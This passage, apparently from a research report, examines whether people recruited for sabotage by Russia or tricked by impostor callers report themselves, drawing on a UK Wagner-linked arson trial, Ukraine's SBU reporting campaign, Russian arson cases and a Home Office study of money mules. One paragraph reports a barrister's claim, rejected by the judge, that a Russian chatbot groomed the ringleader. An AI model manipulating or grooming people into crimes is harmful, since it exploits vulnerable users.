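Prosecutors charged only Evans and Paulauskas with failing to disclose. Each faced one count about Leyton and one about Mayfair, and the dispute was over what they had believed. The Independent's *Arsonists guilty of attack on Ukraine-linked warehouse for Wagner Group* reports their evidence. Paulauskas, an aviation engineering student, had been friends with Reeves since secondary school and said he hadn't thought anything Reeves told him about the plots was real. Evans said he hadn't taken Earl seriously and had played along to get a refund for bad drugs.

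The jury deliberated for nearly 22 hours. It convicted Evans on the Mayfair count, but cleared him on the Leyton count and Paulauskas on both. Jurors don't give reasons, but the evidence on the two counts was very different. The Leyton evidence was mainly a partial postcode and a question asked after the attack, while the Mayfair evidence included messages about explosives, the target and the price. The judge later said that Evans had known about the Leyton attack in advance. That doesn't necessarily contradict the verdict, since the jurors may have doubted that he knew it was terrorism.

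Evans admitted under cross-examination that when he read online about Earl's arrest, he realised that what he knew and what was on his phone might help the police. He got rid of the phone. Police arrested him on 22 May, six weeks after they arrested Earl.

The jury never had to decide what the men who went to the warehouse knew about Russia. Mensah and Rose had admitted simple arson and disputed only that the fire had endangered life. A building containing flats stood five metres from the warehouse wall, and a lorry driver had been trying to sleep beside the warehouse. Asmena claimed he had known nothing about the arson. The account of when these men learned about Wagner is therefore based on what the prosecution conceded and what the judge concluded from the messages.

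### Would a duty to report bring people forward?

Someone who has only heard about a plot has a strong legal reason to report it at once, because reporting carries little legal risk and staying silent can be punished almost as heavily as taking part. Evans got six years in custody for not reporting an attack that never happened, only a year less than Asmena got for his part in the warehouse arson.

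The threat works only on people who know the law and can tell when it applies. Evans told Earl that he could arrange the Mayfair job if nobody got hurt, because otherwise it would be "terror" level serious. He seems to have thought, wrongly, that burning down an empty shop was not terrorism. The offence also depends on belief, so a friend who treats everything as a joke is at less legal risk than one who asks questions and believes the answers.

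The incentive weakens, and may reverse, for anyone who has already missed the moment. Suppose *q* is the chance that the police will find out anyway, *S* is the sentence for silence if they do, and *r* is the sentence after a late confession. Confessing is the better bet only if

*r* < *q* × *S*.

If *S* is six years and *q* is one in three, reporting late lowers a recruit's expected sentence only if *r* is less than two years. Section 38B offers no fixed discount for a late report, so *r* is uncertain. Prosecutors might well not charge someone who came in a few days late, but Evans could not have counted on that. Some countries instead promise exemption to recruits who come forward in time.

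Earl's arrest should have changed Evans's calculation. With Earl's phone in police hands, *q* might have been 0.9, and Evans would have gained by confessing if he expected a sentence of less than about five years and five months for doing so, but he still said nothing. Earl had told him to erase their messages, and he may have trusted that this was enough. Police never recovered many of them. Evans also had cocaine to sell, and police found 22 bags of it when they came to arrest him.

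Recruits who learn the truth after doing the job have a further reason to keep quiet, because a terrorist connection can increase their sentence even if they didn't know of it. Counsel for Reeves argued at sentencing that it should not count against men who hadn't known, but the judge disagreed. She compared them to a burglar hired to steal a locked case, whose crime is worse if the case turns out to hold medicine for a dying person, whether or not he knew. She treated the connection as a moderate aggravation, reduced because of the men's ignorance. She also ordered Reeves and the three who went to Leyton to serve the whole custodial term for the arson, and to keep the police informed of their whereabouts for 15 years under terrorist notification requirements. The separate aggravation for acting on behalf of a foreign power requires that the offender knew or should have known, and she applied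 it only to Earl.

A recruit who learns that Russia paid for his fire also learns that his offence is more serious than he thought. In many cases, that probably outweighs the duty to report. The trial can't show how many people the duty prompts to come forward, because anyone who reported promptly would not have been on trial.

### Why knowing about Russia changed so little

Three men (Reeves, Mensah and Evans) accepted a task and knew of the Russian link before their arrest without having sought it out. None of them turned himself in, but zero out of three is even weaker evidence than the zero out of sixteen in Lublin. Their decisions also weren't independent, since Reeves and Mensah were friends and either could have sent the other to prison by talking.

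The discovery was also not much of a shock to Reeves and Mensah, who had never thought the work was lawful. They had agreed to burn down a stranger's property for money without asking why, so all they learned was who the customer was. Earl hadn't been deceived at all. CNN found sympathy for Russia's war in his messages, although the judge suspected role play and put his conduct down mainly to greed. A refugee who thinks she is doing a favour, like Anna in Vilnius, has far more reason to be shocked. The Leyton ring is fairly good evidence that learning of a hostile state's involvement isn't enough to make a paid arsonist confess, but it is very weak evidence about people whose handlers have tricked them into believing the work is honest.

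Others around the ring may also have known something. Earl told several online contacts that he worked for a private military company, and one of them, who said he was in the British armed forces, offered him information. Another man filmed the Mayfair premises for Earl and was not charged. The public accounts don't explain why, or what led detectives to Earl after the Madrid fire, though a tip-off is possible.

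No one in the ring had to react to an artificial handler either. Prosecutors described the person writing to Earl as a Russian intelligence operative, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Privet Bot told Earl that Earl reminded him of himself at that age, and nothing in the published messages suggests that Earl doubted he was writing to a human. Earl's barrister, seeking a lighter sentence, told the court that the Russians had gone "trash fishing" with a Russian-language chatbot, as Gardham (2025) reported in *Ringleader behind arson attack and kidnap plot was 'groomed' by Russian chatbot*. The judge rejected the claim that Privet Bot had groomed Earl.

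## Ukraine's campaign to get recruits and targets to report

Since the end of 2024, Ukraine's security service (the SBU) and National Police have run a campaign called "Burn the FSB-man" to reach people before Russia recruits them. It warns Ukrainians that a stranger offering easy money for a fire or a delivery may be working for Russia, and asks them to report the stranger. The Ukrainian verb also means to expose someone, so some English-language outlets translate the name as "Bust" or "Expose" the FSB agent.

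If learning who the sponsor is makes people go to the authorities, they should do so more often in Ukraine than almost anywhere else, because the sponsor is bombing the recruits' own cities and sending a report takes only a few taps on a phone.

### How the campaign works

The SBU (SSU in English) launched a chatbot on Telegram in December 2024, choosing Telegram because Russian services recruit there most often. According to the launch announcement, users can report the app or social network where they received a recruitment offer, the targets the handler proposed, and the handler's phone number or nickname. The SBU guarantees confidentiality. It also warns in the announcement that anyone over 14 can face up to ten years in prison for sabotage and terrorism.

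Everything on that list concerns the handler. A recruit who had already burned a van could also use the chatbot, but he would have to bring up the van himself, just after reading about prison. Ukrainian law exempts some people who come forward in time, but neither the announcement nor the campaign's main page, SSU's *‘Burn the FSB-man’*, mentions this. The campaign seems to be written for people who have received an offer and haven't acted on it.

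People can also phone the SBU. Its hotlines took 36,771 calls in 2025, 23 percent more than in 2024, according to its annual report, *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026). Callers reported everything from separatism to espionage, so the total doesn't show how many called about recruitment.

Olena Semykina, an adviser to the SBU's acting head, says in LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026) that simply informing children doesn't work, because they don't follow television news or read news sites. SBU officers and juvenile police therefore visit schools and universities in every region and hand out flyers with personal phone numbers that pupils can call at any hour. A few days after one such visit in Ternopil region, a student told a juvenile police officer that someone was trying to recruit her. Semykina says the student's report prevented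 a crime and led to the handler's identification.

The campaign also uses billboards, influencers and television spots. Donetsk Regional State Administration's *How Can You Avoid Falling for the Russian Security Services’ Tricks?* (2026) describes a nationwide online lesson that the education ministry, the police and the SBU held in July 2026. Posters in the newest phase show common recruitment scenarios. SSU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* urges people to report "before a crime is committed".

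### The figures so far

The chatbot received fifty messages in its first week, according to dev.ua's *Fifty appeals were received by the SBU in a few days*. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* gives a total of more than 5,000 by April 2025. By late February 2026, the total was more than 18,000.

These totals are only roughly consistent. The SBU counted 13,398 chatbot messages in 2025, or about 1,100 a month. To pass 18,000 by late February, the chatbot must have received about 4,600 more in December 2024 and the first eight weeks of 2026, or at least 1,600 a month. Either people began reporting much more often around the new year, or Semykina's total includes something that the annual report leaves out.

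The police separately count minors who report recruitment attempts. Barsukova (2025), in *Almost 50 children in Ukraine have reported attempted recruitment by Russia*, quotes the head of the juvenile police, Vasyl Bohdan, on children contacted by strangers using fictitious accounts. The count was almost 70 by July 2025, and Ukrinform's *Police receive over 130 reports of Russian intel attempting to recruit minors* gives a higher figure. Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026) puts it at 260 in August 2026. If the police counted the same way throughout, an average of about 14 children came forward each month after July 2025.

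The best-known arrest figure is more than 700 people, about 175 of them under 18. It comes from the SBU's spokesman, Artem Dekhtyarenko, who spoke to the Financial Times in June 2025. Perepechko's *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation* relays it. The BBC and the Irish Times reported the later figures in the table.

| Count | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
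| Chatbot messages | over 5,000 (April 2025) | over 18,000 (February 2026) |
| Minors who told police about an approach | almost 50 (May 2025) | 260 (August 2026) |
| Recruits arrested or identified | over 700 (June 2025) | over 800 |
| Minors among them | about 175 | 240 |

The SBU's figures for 2026 count incidents, so they don't update the arrest total. One arsonist may set several fires, and several people may take part in one bombing. The service recorded more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism that year before it announced the newest phase of the campaign. It and the police solved 249 of them and prevented 84.

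The campaign hasn't stopped the recruiting. In 2025, the campaign's first full year, the SBU counted 870 acts of sabotage and terrorism, nearly a third more than in 2024. Child recruitment may be falling in Kharkiv region, where ZMINA's *Forty-four cases of child recruitment by Russian special services* (2026) lists 19 cases in 2024, 19 in 2025, and six in the first half of 2026. But in October 2026 the SBU was still announcing cases that involved minors, including the murder of an army instructor in Rivne region (SSU, 2026). Without knowing how many people the Russians approached each year, it's hard to tell whether the campaign is working or the handlers have gone elsewhere.

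### Who has come forward

The campaign's best-known successes involve six teenagers who received awards from the SBU and the police in 2025. Two of them, aged 14 and 17, live in Kryvyi Rih. Handlers contacted them separately and offered them money to set fire to military vehicles. According to the SBU, both refused and reported the offers immediately. The SBU later honoured three pupils from Cherkasy schools and a 16-year-old from Synelnykove, a town near the front. A handler had wanted the 16-year-old to burn mobile phone towers and an army depot, and put psychological pressure on him when he didn't agree.

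All six reported an approach, so none of them counts as a self-report.

The line between targets who report an approach and recruits who turn themselves in may be less sharp than the announcements suggest. The handlers had already sent the Kryvyi Rih teenagers and the boy from Synelnykove detailed instructions for making and using flammable mixtures. Perhaps handlers send these to everybody who answers. But a boy who agreed and went to the police the next day would be a self-reporter, and the SBU would have little reason to mention at an award ceremony that he had first agreed.

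ZMINA's *Almost 50 children told police about attempted recruitment* (2025) mentions similar cases, in which at least two schoolchildren from Ternopil region and some from Kirovohrad region contacted the police instead of agreeing. The student who spoke to an officer after the school visit also seems to have reported a recruitment attempt.

One case ZMINA describes may be different. A schoolgirl in Ternopil region agreed, at least in words, to cooperate because someone had secretly taken explicit photographs from her phone and was threatening to publish them. If she then went to the police, hers would be a brave self-report, but ZMINA doesn't say how the case came to light. She could be the student in Semykina's story.

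These published cases include one possible self-report and no clear ones. They are weak evidence of how many self-reports the SBU has on file. The SBU says in its annual report that much of its counterintelligence work stays secret, and publicizing self-reports would muddle the campaign's message that people who work for the Russians go to prison.

### What keeps a recruit from reporting

Some recruits don't know they have anything to report, because handlers disguise tasks as "quests", treasure hunts with cash prizes. In December 2024 police and the SBU caught a group of 15- and 16-year-olds in Kharkiv who received map locations through a Telegram channel, then went there to photograph, film and describe the surroundings. According to the SBU, two friends in the city who got such tasks thought they were playing a game. UNN's *Teenagers performed FSB tasks under the guise of a quest game*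 adds that the group was also assigned arson and correcting the aim of Russian strikes, tasks that are harder to mistake for a game. Officers caught them photographing air defences, and one of them faces life imprisonment.

Handlers can also pose as the service that recruits are supposed to call. In 2026, the SBU warned that Russian operatives were phoning people while posing as SBU or police officers, accusing them of things such as buying medicine from Russian websites, and sending fake summonses with forged signatures of senior officials. They then offered to make the case disappear in return for a task. Police are investigating 449 frauds of this kind, and Euromaidan Press reports that the same method is now used for recruitment. To the victim, the threat would seem to come from the SBU, so calling its hotline would look like a very bad idea.

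Callers take a friendlier approach with older people. According to Semykina, they get people's details from pharmacy databases, pose as SBU officers and ask for help against a soldier who is supposedly working for the enemy. They may ask the person to follow the soldier or leave a package under his car at five in the morning. Most of the targets are over 70. One military pensioner was so convinced that when officers detained him, he couldn't believe he hadn't been working for his own country. Russians whom impostors trick into attacks are in much the same position.

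A recruit who does find out may be afraid of the handler. Andrii Niebytov, deputy head of the National Police, told the news outlet Babel that recruiting became systematic in early 2024. Police say handlers start with a harmless errand, move on to more serious crimes and then use threats or blackmail to keep control. The private photographs in the Ternopil case are one means of blackmail. Handlers could also easily use the videos they usually ask for of each task, although Niebytov doesn't describe this. After the first fire, they have everything the SBU would need for a prosecution and can threaten to send it. This threat wouldn't work on a recruit who knew that coming forward was safe, which is another reason it matters that the campaign doesn't mention the exemption.

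Recruits may be monitored through their own phones. In a case in Rivne, a handler reportedly installed tracking software on the phone of a girl whom investigators suspect of fatally poisoning a soldier, and monitored her remotely. If she had opened the SBU's chatbot, he might have seen it. Russians have also made copies of the chatbot, according to UNN's *Burn" the FSB agent" effectively*, so a recruit could confess to them by mistake. Calling the officers' numbers on the school flyers from someone else's phone helps with both problems.

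Fear of prison is probably the most common obstacle, and the authorities' statements about it are confusing. Semykina has said that anyone who agrees to work for a foreign service risks up to 15 years in prison or a life sentence. According to Ukrinform's *No jail for child saboteurs, but parents liable*, the police say that children don't go to jail for sabotage but that their parents can be held responsible. When Dekhtyarenko spoke to the Financial Times, no court had yet tried a minor in these cases, so a 16-year-old had no example of what would happen to him. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Teens for Espionage and Sabotage via Telegram* quotes Yulia Gorbunova of Human Rights Watch, who said that the authorities must put rehabilitation first and detain children only as a last resort. A teenager who believed they would do so would be less afraid to report.

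Ukrainian recruits may have fewer reasons to avoid the police than recruits elsewhere in Europe. In Dekhtyarenko's profile of those caught, published by the Ukrainian media organisation IMI, 22 percent were minors, 55 percent were unemployed and only 7 percent had previous convictions. About a quarter of the perpetrators in ICCT's dataset of attacks in Europe had a criminal record. However, the SBU says that many recruits are addicted to drugs or gambling, and an addict who needs the money is unlikely to give up a handler who pays.

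The campaign's most direct response is to make people afraid of the handler. Semykina tells pupils that they won't earn 200 hryvnias (a few dollars) and could instead be killed or maimed. She cites the two boys in Ivano-Frankivsk whose handlers set off the bomb the boys were carrying. This warning should work even on recruits who don't care who the sponsor is, though the same fear didn't stop Vlad.

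### What the arrested recruits knew

Dekhtyarenko said that most of the 700 had carried out their tasks knowingly and that the Russians had deceived some of them. If he is right, hundreds of Ukrainians found out or guessed who was directing them and didn't turn themselves in.

The SBU has reasons to say the suspects knew what they were doing. It arrested them, and a saboteur who acted knowingly is easier to convict and to justify locking up, especially when he is 15. The claim also supports the campaign's warning that nobody can plead ignorance. The suspects have reason to say they did not know.

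It's also unclear whether "knowingly" means that most recruits knew they were committing a crime or knew they were doing it for Russia. The SBU writes in its annual report that teenagers take their tasks for a game or quest and that Russians often use them without telling them what the task is for. Both statements could be true, because three quarters of those arrested were adults. But it's still unclear how many recruits learned who was directing them before they were arrested.

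The campaign is slowly changing how much recruits know about who directs them. In 2023, a young man who got $100 to burn an army car might have thought he was settling somebody's private quarrel. After more than a year of television spots and billboards, that is much harder to believe, and a recruit who claims it in 2026 has probably avoided thinking about it. In the FBI's terms for money mules, the campaign turns unwitting recruits into witting ones, though it may persuade fewer of them to go to the police.

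### Why 5,000 reports and 700 arrests give no rate

Combining the two best-known figures, 5,000 people who reported and 700 who were arrested, may give a misleading reporting rate. The result is 88 percent (5,000 out of 5,700), or 96 percent with the later totals.

The 5,000 are mostly reports of approaches. The annual report sorts messages the SBU received in 2025 by subject, and one list includes 4,985 about offers to commit arson, 269 about offers to plant explosives and 496 about recruitment by Russia. There is no category for people who had already accepted. If any wrote in, their messages may be among the 3,328 listed as "other".

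The number of messages also isn't a count of people, because ten people may each report the same offer from the same handler, and a mother or a teacher can send a report about a child. The arrests start in spring 2024, but the chatbot didn't open until that December, so a recruit whom the SBU arrested in August couldn't have used it.

Even if each message came from a different person, the result would depend almost entirely on a number that the SBU hasn't published. Let *s* be the share of the 5,000 who had already accepted or done a task and had found out what it was, and let *k* be the share of the 700 who had found out before their arrest. Leaving out everyone who kept quiet and was never caught, the self-report rate is

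5,000*s* / (5,000*s* + 700*k*).

Dekhtyarenko's "most" might mean that *k* is 0.6, which would make 420 people. The rate would then be:

| Share of reports from recruits who had accepted (*s*) | Self-reports | Self-report rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 54% |

No published evidence rules out any of these rows, although one in ten seems far too high for a campaign aimed at people who have just received an offer.

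The figures for minors look more comparable but are misleading in the same way. *Ukraine police report 70 minors targeted for recruitment by Russian secret services* (Pavliuk, 2025) says that almost 70 children had reported approaches, and that 62 had taken part in 65 acts of sabotage since the start of 2025. The first group reported offers and the second accepted them, so the figures don't show that about half of the children whom Russians contact go to the police. Neither figure includes children who deleted the message, who are probably by far the largest group.

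Still, Ukraine would be a better place to measure the self-report rate than Germany or Poland. Police files overstate the rate less when police catch more of the recruits who stay silent, and the Ukrainian authorities seem to catch many of them. An SBU deputy head once claimed in an agency release that the service had found the perpetrator in every case. The SBU's figures for 2026 are lower, at 249 of more than 300 cases, and the police report solving about 80 percent of that year's terrorist attacks. If the SBU catches 80 percent of the recruits who know who directs them and stay silent, and the true self-report rate is 10 percent, its files would show about 12 percent, compared with 25 percent in the earlier invented example.

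That applies only to recruits who burn or blow something up. A recruit who photographed a bridge for $50 and then regretted it leaves no incident to solve, and he probably has the least to lose by reporting.

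## Russians tricked into attacks by impostors

Since 2022, callers posing as FSB officers, police or bank staff have persuaded people in Russia to set fire to military enlistment offices, banks and police cars. Many of these people thought they were helping their own government catch criminals. Few recruits could be more shocked to learn the truth, but most seem to have learned it from the officers who arrested them, or later, so their cases reveal little about whether discovery alone leads people to turn themselves in.

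*The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona, gives the most thorough count. It lists 187 such attacks by the end of 2024, with six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Over the same three years, arson attacks by opponents of the war fell from 71 to 21 to one.

### How a phone call leads to a fire

Callers usually begin by saying that a thief is about to empty the person's account or take out a loan in their name, and that the savings must go to a "safe account" at once. The victim loses everything, often including money borrowed from several banks. Most hear nothing more. Callers tell others that the thieves are hiding in an enlistment office or a bank, and that the security forces need somebody to cause a panic there so they can make arrests. They say the victim will be doing a civic duty and will get the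 savings back.

The callers use forged documents to persuade people who doubt them. Eduard Ovcharenko, a 52-year-old sailor, hesitated until they sent him a photograph of an order appointing him to a task "of state importance", supposedly planned by the head of Russia's Investigative Committee. An 82-year-old woman in Perm spoke to her callers 155 times in nine days. Callers forbid victims to discuss the operation, and have made some sign a non-disclosure agreement covering state secrets.

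The callers also use their cover story to discredit the people a target might ask if they had doubts. They told Olga Morozova, a 77-year-old from Kaluga, that the enlistment office housed men who were going to fight for Ukraine. They told others that the bank's staff were the thieves.

Mediazona found no one with a clear anti-war stance among those convicted, and several of them had character references praising their support for the president. Some shouted "Glory to Ukraine" at the scene, apparently because the callers told them to.

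Money was a motive as well as loyalty. Most wanted their money back. The callers promised Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old from St Petersburg, a reward of 50,000 roubles (less than $500) and threatened her with a million-rouble debt if she refused. A few people may have known that they were dealing with thieves. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* (2023) describes a 63-year-old, Aisulu, who told police that scammers had stolen 100,000 roubles from her and promised to return it if she set fire to cash machines. If she knew at the time that they were scammers, she carried on anyway. But she may have started calling them scammers only after her arrest.

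Nobody has established who directs the callers. Russian prosecutors blame organisations linked to Kyiv, while the Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls. Researchers from the Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime found that fraudulent call centres in Ukraine advertised for staff who hated Russia but moved the stolen money offshore. A victim who learns that the FSB officer was an impostor may therefore still not know whether they worked for an intelligence service or a gang.

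### The wave of December 2024

Sixty-five of the 92 attacks in 2024 took place between 13 and 27 December. The wave started at an enlistment office in Yekaterinburg, where Dmitry Baranov, 21, threw several Molotov cocktails after reportedly losing 3 million roubles (almost $30,000). Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* (2024) describes later attacks, including some on post offices and government service centres, which callers hadn't targeted before. In St Petersburg, a security camera recorded an elderly woman pouring liquid over Sberbank cash machines, lighting it and filming the fire. Police detained a 68-year-old who lived nearby.

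Most of those detained were pensioners, according to the state news agency TASS, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Wave of Attempted Arson Attacks Hits Russia* (2024). In Mediazona's earliest count, from April 2023, 11 of 16 arsonists were over 55. But police in the St Petersburg area arrested three younger people, aged 17, 18 and 20, over the fires of 20 December.

The authorities had warned the public long before. Meduza's *Russian authorities issue warning over phone scammers* (2023) reports statements that the Prosecutor General's Office and the Interior Ministry issued days after an earlier wave of at least 37 attacks in six days. Such warnings may do little for people already under a caller's influence, because scammers are also part of the callers' story. A warning that fraudsters are active can make a woman who thinks she is helping the FSB catch them more certain of her mission.

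### Teenagers and the dating bot

In July 2026 the FSB described a version aimed at young people. The government newspaper Российская газета gives the fullest account in *46 подростков задержаны в РФ за теракты и диверсии* (2026). A boy meets a "girl" on Daivinchik, a dating bot on Telegram. She asks him to share his location so they can find each other in a shopping centre, or to buy a ticket through a phishing link. He then receives a short, self-deleting video in which a Ukrainian soldier thanks him for supplying coordinates for a drone strike or for donating to the Ukrainian army.

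A man then phones the boy, claiming to be from the FSB, the police or the financial monitoring agency, and tells him that he has committed a serious crime and that he and his parents will go to prison. The caller says the boy can redeem himself by carrying out a special task, such as testing the security of a building or punishing the Ukrainian agents who supposedly own a petrol station.

The handlers in effect stage the boy's discovery that he has been serving the enemy, and somebody claiming to be from the authorities calls before he can decide whether to go to them. If the account is accurate, the handlers are counting on a frightened teenager wanting to put things right with the state, though the threat to his parents might be enough by itself.

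The FSB said that it and other agencies had detained 46 of the bot's users, aged 12 to 22, between July 2025 and July 2026. By late October the total was 56, aged 12 to 24, according to *ФСБ заявила о задержании 56 человек, вовлеченных в диверсии через "Дайвинчик"* on the state broadcaster's site Вести.ru. Eight of the ten new detainees were minors. These figures come from one side in the war, which blames Ukraine for every case, and independent outlets have mostly reported them as the FSB's claims.

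The Investigative Committee separately counts 57 minors aged 14 to 17 whose cases investigators have sent to court, according to Lenta.ru's *ФСБ и МВД задержали более 50 подростков-диверсантов* (2026). It says that Ukrainian handlers lure people with promises of high earnings, whereas Российская газета writes that nobody recruited through the dating bot got any money. Some teenagers may appear in both counts, so adding them together could overstate the total.

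The threats are a simpler explanation for why the boys didn't go to their parents than the one in Российская газета, which suggests that families talk too little. *«Всех твоих родителей посадят»* (2026), from the pro-Kremlin tabloid Life.ru, reports that a Moscow schoolboy said in a video the FSB published that callers had threatened to have his parents jailed before he set fire to a petrol station. He was a suspect being filmed by his captors, so his account deserves some caution.

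### When they learned the truth

The table covers people whose cases include some information about this moment. Most of that information comes from Mediazona and Meduza. Ivanova's case comes from a Russian Supreme Court ruling, *Кассационное определение* (2025), and the last case comes from Lenta.ru's *Желание помочь российской контрразведке обернулось для подростка встречей с силовиками* (2026).

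| Person | How the truth reached them | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Yelena Belova, 65, Moscow, 2022 | Unclear; callers had told her that the police were "bandits" | Arrest |
| Olga, 67, Nizhny Tagil, 2023 | Police stopped her; the caller rang to say that they were fake | Charges unclear |
| Olga Morozova, 77, Kaluga, 2023 | Police detained her at the scene | One-year suspended sentence |
| Zhumagul Kurbanova, 66, St Petersburg, 2023 | Officers came to her home at 2 a.m. | 10 years |
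| Tuaita Shamsudinova, Tver, 2023 | She worked it out and the caller admitted it | Not reported |
| Elena Degtereva, 49, Komsomolsk-on-Amur | Her son told her beforehand, but she didn't believe him | Arrest and conviction |
| Zhanna Romanovskaya, 55, Vladimir | Her boss told her beforehand, but she didn't believe him | Conviction |
| Ekaterina Babaeva, 49, and her son Maxim, 17, Nizhny Novgorod region, 2023 | Police detained them at the scene | 13 years; four and a half years |
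| Galina Ivanova, St Petersburg, 2023 | Bystanders seized her while she was on the phone to the caller | 10 years |
| Boy, 16, Leningrad region, 2026 | Police traced him | Detention |

Only Shamsudinova seems to have known the truth before she had contact with the police. The callers had persuaded her to "make a small fire" at an enlistment office to pay off loans she didn't have. When she realised what had happened and tried to shame the man on the phone, he answered, "The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer." His reply gave her a reason to stay away from the police. Mediazona doesn't report what she did next.

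After setting the fire, Kurbanova went home expecting thanks. When two plainclothes officers knocked that night, she opened the door calmly, and she later told the court she hadn't realised they had come about a crime. Meduza's *St. Petersburg resident given 10 years in prison for arson* (2024) reports that, according to investigators, she called the "instigators" from the scene and fled. She had recorded a report for the callers and left, which is consistent with either account.

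People who think they are working for the police mostly don't hide from them. Many of the early arsonists attacked guarded buildings in view of security cameras. In August 2026 a 20-year-old in Dzerzhinsk burned a police car on camera for what he thought was an FSB task, according to Lenta.ru's *Россиянин ради задания от ФСБ поджег под камерами полицейскую машину* (2026). The police often arrive within minutes, so recruits have almost no time to find out who directs them, let alone report it. The 16-year-old in the table believed he was helping counterintelligence and rescuing his family, but he still climbed a fence to reach the police car and ran off afterwards. Recruits on a "secret operation" may think that running away is part of it.

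Degtereva and Romanovskaya set fires even after being told the truth. Degtereva made her Molotov cocktails in front of her son, who told her the callers were fraudsters and blocked her way, but she pushed him aside. Romanovskaya told her boss that she had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the FSB and asked him to keep quiet. Mediazona doesn't report that either man called the police, though calling might have prevented the fires.

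The deception does not always end with arrest. Olga in Nizhny Tagil was already telling officers about the strange man from the bank when he phoned again to warn her that the officers were impostors. Ivanova kept talking on the phone while the police detained her. Witnesses said she had already soaked herself in lighter fluid and threatened to set herself and others on fire. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years for military recruitment office arson* (2025) reports that she had received hundreds of calls in the month before.

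Two people died before anyone could establish what they knew about the people contacting them. Scammers had persuaded a 76-year-old retired engineer near St Petersburg to sell his flat. He tried to burn an enlistment office in August 2023 and died the next day, reportedly by suicide. Petr Vetchinkin, an 18-year-old student in Moscow, killed himself shortly before New Year 2025. His mother said that strangers had been messaging and phoning him all day and that he had refused to carry out an attack.

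### Whether anyone went to the police first

None of the arson cases Mediazona describes begins with the arsonist surrendering to police. Its reporters read 45 published verdicts and found full confessions in 39, but they mention no court that credited a defendant with voluntary surrender, which can reduce a sentence in Russia.

Lyubov Shulina, 73, comes closest to having turned herself in. She reported the theft of her savings to the police, though Mediazona doesn't say whether she did so before or after she set fire to an enlistment office in Pervouralsk. At her trial for the fire, the judge used the report against her, reasoning that she couldn't plead difficult circumstances because she had already exercised her legal rights. She got an 18-month suspended sentence.

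The clearest self-report comes from a courier who had not set any fires. РЕН ТВ's *Обманутый мошенниками подросток обратился в полицию и оказался за решеткой* (2026), from a pro-Kremlin television channel, reports on Dmitry Psoma, who had just turned 18 and signed a contract for delivery work at 5,000 roubles a trip. His first two deliveries went smoothly. For the third, his employers told him to collect a parcel from a bench, and he found 400,000 roubles in it. He took it home, told his grandmother not to touch it and went to the police, where he learned that he had been moving money for fraudsters. The police jailed him anyway, and he was still in pre-trial detention on his next birthday, although his family had repaid the victim in full.

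Psoma's handlers had posed as an employer, so he had no secret mission to protect and no reason to distrust the police. He had also done something much less serious than setting fire to a building. One case can't show which of these mattered, and the account comes mainly from his grandmother. But it would hardly have encouraged viewers who were considering coming forward.

An arsonist who discovers the truth has more to lose by going to the police. Courts treat these fires as deliberate crimes, and in 23 of the 45 verdicts the judges found that defendants had colluded with the people who had robbed them. A woman who tells the police that a fake FSB officer sent her is therefore confessing to her part in a conspiracy.

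She also can't predict her sentence. Of the 56 people whose sentences Mediazona knew, 30 got suspended sentences and 13 went to prison. Investigators had brought terrorism charges in 28 cases, and Mediazona couldn't work out why, since others who had done much the same thing kept their freedom. The Supreme Court upheld Ivanova's ten-year sentence, the minimum for a terrorist act, though it noted that she had actively helped the investigation and paid for the damage. In September 2025 a court gave Alexei Belozersky 14 years for a fire that caused 2,700 roubles in damage, according to The New Times' *50-year-old Yekaterinburg resident sentenced to 14 years in prison* (2025).

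Recruits who learn the truth from the arresting officer can no longer turn themselves in, so the absence of self-reports among 187 attacks does not show that discovery has no effect. In the published cases, only Shamsudinova and perhaps Aisulu knew while they were still free, which is far too few to calculate a rate.

The 187 also would not include a woman who believed her son, poured away the petrol and called the police. The FSB reminds the public that people who give timely warning or voluntarily abandon a crime escape liability, but it hasn't published how many have done so.

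## British money mules: who went to the bank or the police

Money mules have a better chance than the Russian arsonists of finding out the truth before the police reach them, because they work from home on a phone and a bank transfer attracts less immediate attention than a fire. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study by the polling company Ipsos for the UK Home Office, gives the fullest account of what they do next. It describes nine people who moved criminal money without knowing it. Four of them contacted a bank, the police or the national fraud helpline before any of these contacted them. That is a much higher share than among the saboteurs, though the way Ipsos found its interviewees probably explains part of the gap.

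### How Ipsos found nine mules

Ipsos emailed 150,000 members of a research panel and advertised on social media. It asked those who replied whether they would consider offers such as £500 for access to their bank account, and only people who said yes to at least one such offer could take the full survey. In two rounds between December 2024 and May 2025, 208 people completed it. Of these, 99 said that in the past five years they had moved money for someone else through their own account, or had let someone use their account or card for payment. Together they described 251 separate jobs.

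Finding people to interview was much harder. Ipsos contacted 159 people, heard back from 73 and screened 41. Twelve were eligible and nine gave interviews, seven women and two men aged 24 to 40. Six of the 41 were fraud victims who had never moved money for anyone, so some of the 99 people in the survey may also be victims rather than mules.

The rules excluded anyone who was under 18, still moving money or facing prosecution. Ipsos gave £30 to charity instead of paying interviewees, which put off 13 of the 73. Those who took part often wanted to warn others, and people who will give up an hour to warn strangers are probably more willing than most to ring a bank. Excluding everyone facing prosecution also removed many of the mules who carried on until somebody caught them. Both choices were sensible for the study, but they raise the share of interviewees who reported.

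All nine interviewees were what the FBI calls unwitting mules, meaning they did not know they were part of a crime. For information on mules who know more, the study relies on eleven professionals: four from law enforcement, five from support organisations and two from banks.

### Linda's six days as a translator

Linda (Ipsos changed all the names) had a zero-hours contract and was looking for a permanent job she could do from home. After a phone interview, a company offered her work as a translator at £10 an hour. Its clients would pay into her bank account, and she would keep 3 percent and pass the rest to her manager. She had never worked as a contractor, so she looked up how contractors get paid, and the arrangement seemed normal.

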